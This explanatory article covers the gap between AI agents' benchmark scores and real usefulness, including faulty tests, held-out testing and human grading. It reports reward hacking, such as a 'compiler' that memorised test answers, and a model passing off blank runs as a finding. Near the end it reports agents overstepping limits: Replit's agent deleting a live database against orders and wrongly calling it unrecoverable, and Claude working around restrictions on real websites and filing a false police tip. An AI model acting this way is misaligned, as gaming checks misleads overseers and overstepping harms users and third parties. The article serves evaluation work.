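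METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the human solution took, so a passing submission was useful, but much less so than a finished one. The estimates are rough because METR's staff based them on a comparison of the agent's code with the human solution. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software teams. The sample of four passing submissions is also very small. By the formula for clean runs, four rejections out of four are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%.

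### What the maintainers would merge

A larger study the next year, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had a result in that range. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three projects supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after METR adjusted for their strictness.

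To set a baseline, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' verdicts were on average 24 points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. From the unadjusted gap alone, a reader would blame the agents for disagreements that reviewers also have about human work.

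The reasons for rejection show progress that the acceptance rate alone does not. Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

The tests failed good work much less often than they passed bad work. The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a good patch for only one task.

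METR says the agents may well be capable of meeting the maintainers' standard. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models tested are also old by now. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figure of one half shouldn't be applied to this autumn's models, but anyone can test them with the same method.

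### Tests the agent never sees

The gap can widen when an agent has the tests in front of it while it works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programs to write, from a parser for JSON (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the kernel of an operating system (about 110,000). Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them exercises one feature. The held-out tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both at once. The measure is a subtraction:

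```
gap = pass rate on visible tests - pass rate on held-out tests
```

The held-out tests check only what the specification requires, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so a correct program has a gap of zero.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the experiment organised its repeated attempts. Gaps were larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the program, although size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the trend that Zhao and colleagues fitted. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where an agent passed every visible test and no held-out one. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

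Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure without doing what the measure stands for. The term fits their most striking case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs with their answers. It fits less clearly when a program's features each work alone but break when combined, because an agent that tried honestly to design a large system and wasn't good enough would produce the same gap. The finding that weaker models have larger gaps is also consistent with that explanation. Either way, someone judging a demonstration can no longer tell a good program from a bad one by whether it passes all the visible tests.

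A buyer can copy the idea with little effort. Suppose the developer of the shop's agent tests refunds, address changes and cancellations in separate conversations, and the agent passes every test. The buyer can then write a few conversations in which one customer has moved house, wants to cancel the lamp and wants a refund for the headphones. The buyer doesn't show these to the developer.

### When the test is wrong

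The tests so far have mostly been too lenient, but tests can also fail good work. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended to other developers, has many such faults. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

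The faults fall into four types, and three of them push scores down:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests too strict | They demand details of the code that the prompt doesn't mention, so working solutions fail | Too low |
| Prompt incomplete | It leaves out a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess | Too low |
| Prompt misleading | It points to behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |
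| Tests too thin | They barely check the requested feature, so half-finished solutions pass | Too high |

In one task, the prompt specifies how to print a table of contents, down to the spacing, and its examples start with one space. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails them.

Models can pass some of the faulty tasks. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, but only about 512 tasks (70%) are sound, so the best model must have passed at least about 75 faulty ones. Some of those probably had thin tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly, or remember the original solution, which is public for these tasks. So nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting 30%. Dan and colleagues instead repaired or removed the faulty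 tasks one at a time, which is slower.

Customer-service tests have the same problem. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors. When the expected records are wrong, an agent that follows the airline's policy usually fails, while one that makes the same mistake as the task's author passes. An agent that passes 80% of the 26 correct tasks would score 42% on the full set if it failed all the faulty ones and 90% if it passed them all.

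Few benchmarks have had this sort of scrutiny. The research group Epoch AI has started reviewing them. In one batch in October, it rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Judging a sample

A shop can check an automatic score against a person's judgement without a research group. Suppose its agent handled 100 varied requests, and a program that compares the records passed 80 of them. The support manager picks 20 of the passes and 10 of the failures at random, then adds 10 requests that her own staff handled. Somebody removes the labels and shuffles the 40 cases. For each one, she decides whether she would have sent it out unchanged. If not, she notes why and how long it would take to fix.

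Say she accepts 14 of the 20 passes and two of the 10 failures. The estimate for all 100 requests is

```
80 × 14/20 + 20 × 2/10 = 60
```

The program's count of 80 was therefore about 20 too high, even though it also wrongly failed some cases. If she accepts nine of the 10 cases from her staff, the agent's acceptance rate is about two thirds of theirs (60/90).

A sample this small gives only a rough answer. The Wilson interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 48% to 85%, which by itself puts the total between about 42 and 72. That would still be enough to reject a claim that 80 of the 100 replies were ready to send. Her reasons are at least as useful as the count. If most of the rejected replies have the right refund but a rude tone, changing the instructions may fix them, whereas refunds for the wrong item need a change to the tool.

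Another model may be an unreliable judge, even though using one would save effort. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed tracking AI's abilities at work by giving it tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and judging the results as one would judge a colleague's. The group later expanded this into a set of 11 tasks from its own work week, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles.

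*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted Epoch's tasks. People graded each result against a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues count that as a failed task, since Epoch would send back an employee's work if it met 65% of the list. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier items.

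One of Astra's mistakes shows why a person had to do the grading. In a small pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a completed experiment and a clearly stated finding could have passed this report. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded, hard-to-read chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

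The next round, in November, used newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the important findings.

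The one clear success was data center analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. Epoch needs this kind of work because it publishes estimates of the size of data centers. Matching a contractor is a lower standard than matching an employee, but companies regularly pay for contractor-level work. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

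Epoch judged its own work by its own taste, on a handful of tasks, so another organisation could get quite different numbers. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is a broader test that uses freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's result with what a paid professional delivered for the same job, and the score is the share of jobs where the AI's result is at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index started. Eight months later, the best agent used Claude Fable 5 and scored about 16%.

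The index's low level and steep rise are both real. It may understate how much work clients would accept, since some would take a slightly worse logo for a small fraction of the price.

### Why an imperfect agent can still be useful

An agent that meets 65% of a rubric can't replace the employee, but it may still save the employee time. If somebody checks the work before it goes anywhere, a mistake costs a repair instead of a lost customer. The agent pays off when

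```
time to check + time to repair < time to do the job from scratch
```

METR's 2025 study gives rough values for two of the three numbers. The repair took an estimated 42 minutes and the original job 78, so the agent saves time only if checking its code takes less than 36 minutes. A maintainer who can read and understand the code in 20 minutes saves 16 minutes, while one who needs 45 loses nine.

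People seem to misjudge this easily. In another METR experiment from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the slowdown is a little less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so repairs take less time, but longer patches also take longer to read.

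Review therefore helps most where checking is much quicker than doing. Anyone at Epoch can see at a glance that a chart is too crowded. Lean can check a proof that nobody could read, and a security flaw is easy to believe once the tester sees the program crash. Even an unreliable agent is useful in such cases, because its user can run it several times and keep a good result.

If an agent reviews 40 files for security problems and reports that it found none, the only way to be sure is to read the files again.

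### What organisations report

Companies that use agents seem to rely heavily on people to check them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. In the survey, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The survey is a year old and the models have changed, so agents may now run longer between checks. But the survey helps explain how agents with mediocre benchmark scores can be useful at work, because the benchmarks score the agent without the person who checks it.

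A lot of the other evidence comes from firms that sell agents. Salesforce, for example, analyses usage data from its own Agentforce platform and reports that deploying agents led to four times higher growth in retailers' online sales. But retailers that adopt agents early may be growing faster anyway, and without random assignment the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the agents. Salesforce also reports that the rate at which customers are passed to a person has held steady as usage grew. That's encouraging if the agents are solving the problems, but the rate would look much the same for a while if agents had falsely told some customers that everything was done, like the hotel guest in Microsoft's example, who finds out at check-in.

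Vendors' figures still have some value, and vendors are often the only ones with the data. Better evidence comes from customers who had to deal with the results. For example, Mozilla repaired Firefox after testing Mythos Preview on it, and Epoch changed how it makes charts. A prospective buyer could ask the vendor for a customer's own record of how many outputs its staff used unchanged, repaired or threw away, and who decided.

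### Two agents that acted before anyone looked

Review can prevent damage only if it happens before a mistake takes effect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's restore function.

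Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and the harness still let the agent delete the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company was separating its development databases from the live ones. That separation would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did. The agent's wrong advice about restoring the data was a separate problem, because a user who believed it might have given up on records that still existed.

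The second case comes from Anthropic, one of the companies that know most about these risks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A test that scores only task completion could count such a workaround as a success, so the problem shows up in the traces and on other people's websites rather than in the score. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

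*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (*Fortune*, 2026) describes one of the cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But nobody detected the tip and reported it to the police for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".
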